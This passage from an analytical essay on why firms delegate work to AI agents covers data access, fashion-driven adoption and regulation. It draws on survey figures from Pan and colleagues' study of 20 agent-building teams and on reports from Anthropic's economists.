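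Access to data matters as well. Programmers already keep their code, its history and its tests where an agent can read them, whereas five of Pan and colleagues' 20 teams had to limit what their agents did because of older systems and the security rules around them. This overlaps with asset specificity, since both concern knowledge that is hard to move. The difference is that a firm can fix poor access with an engineering project, which won't help if the knowledge is only in somebody's head.

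If firms were following fashion, they would delegate without much regard to the task, and there are signs of this. Five of the 58 firms had pushed out staff who refused to use AI, and only 39 per cent of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed had compared their agent with another way of doing the job. A firm that never makes the comparison can't be deliberately choosing the cheaper arrangement. The theory can still hold if such firms drop agents that cost more than the alternatives. Anthropic's economists heard of abandoned automations, but attributed these to resistance from the experts.

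Regulation seems to have had the least influence so far. Finance, a heavily regulated field, was among the three most common fields for agents in Pan and colleagues' survey, though a bank's involvement in the study may have raised its share. Only 17 per cent of the builders ranked compliance as their main concern, against 38 per cent for technical performance. Three of the 20 teams used models whose files anyone can download, in some cases because rules forbade them to send sensitive data to a supplier. In those cases, the rules affected who ran the model but did not stop the team from using an agent.
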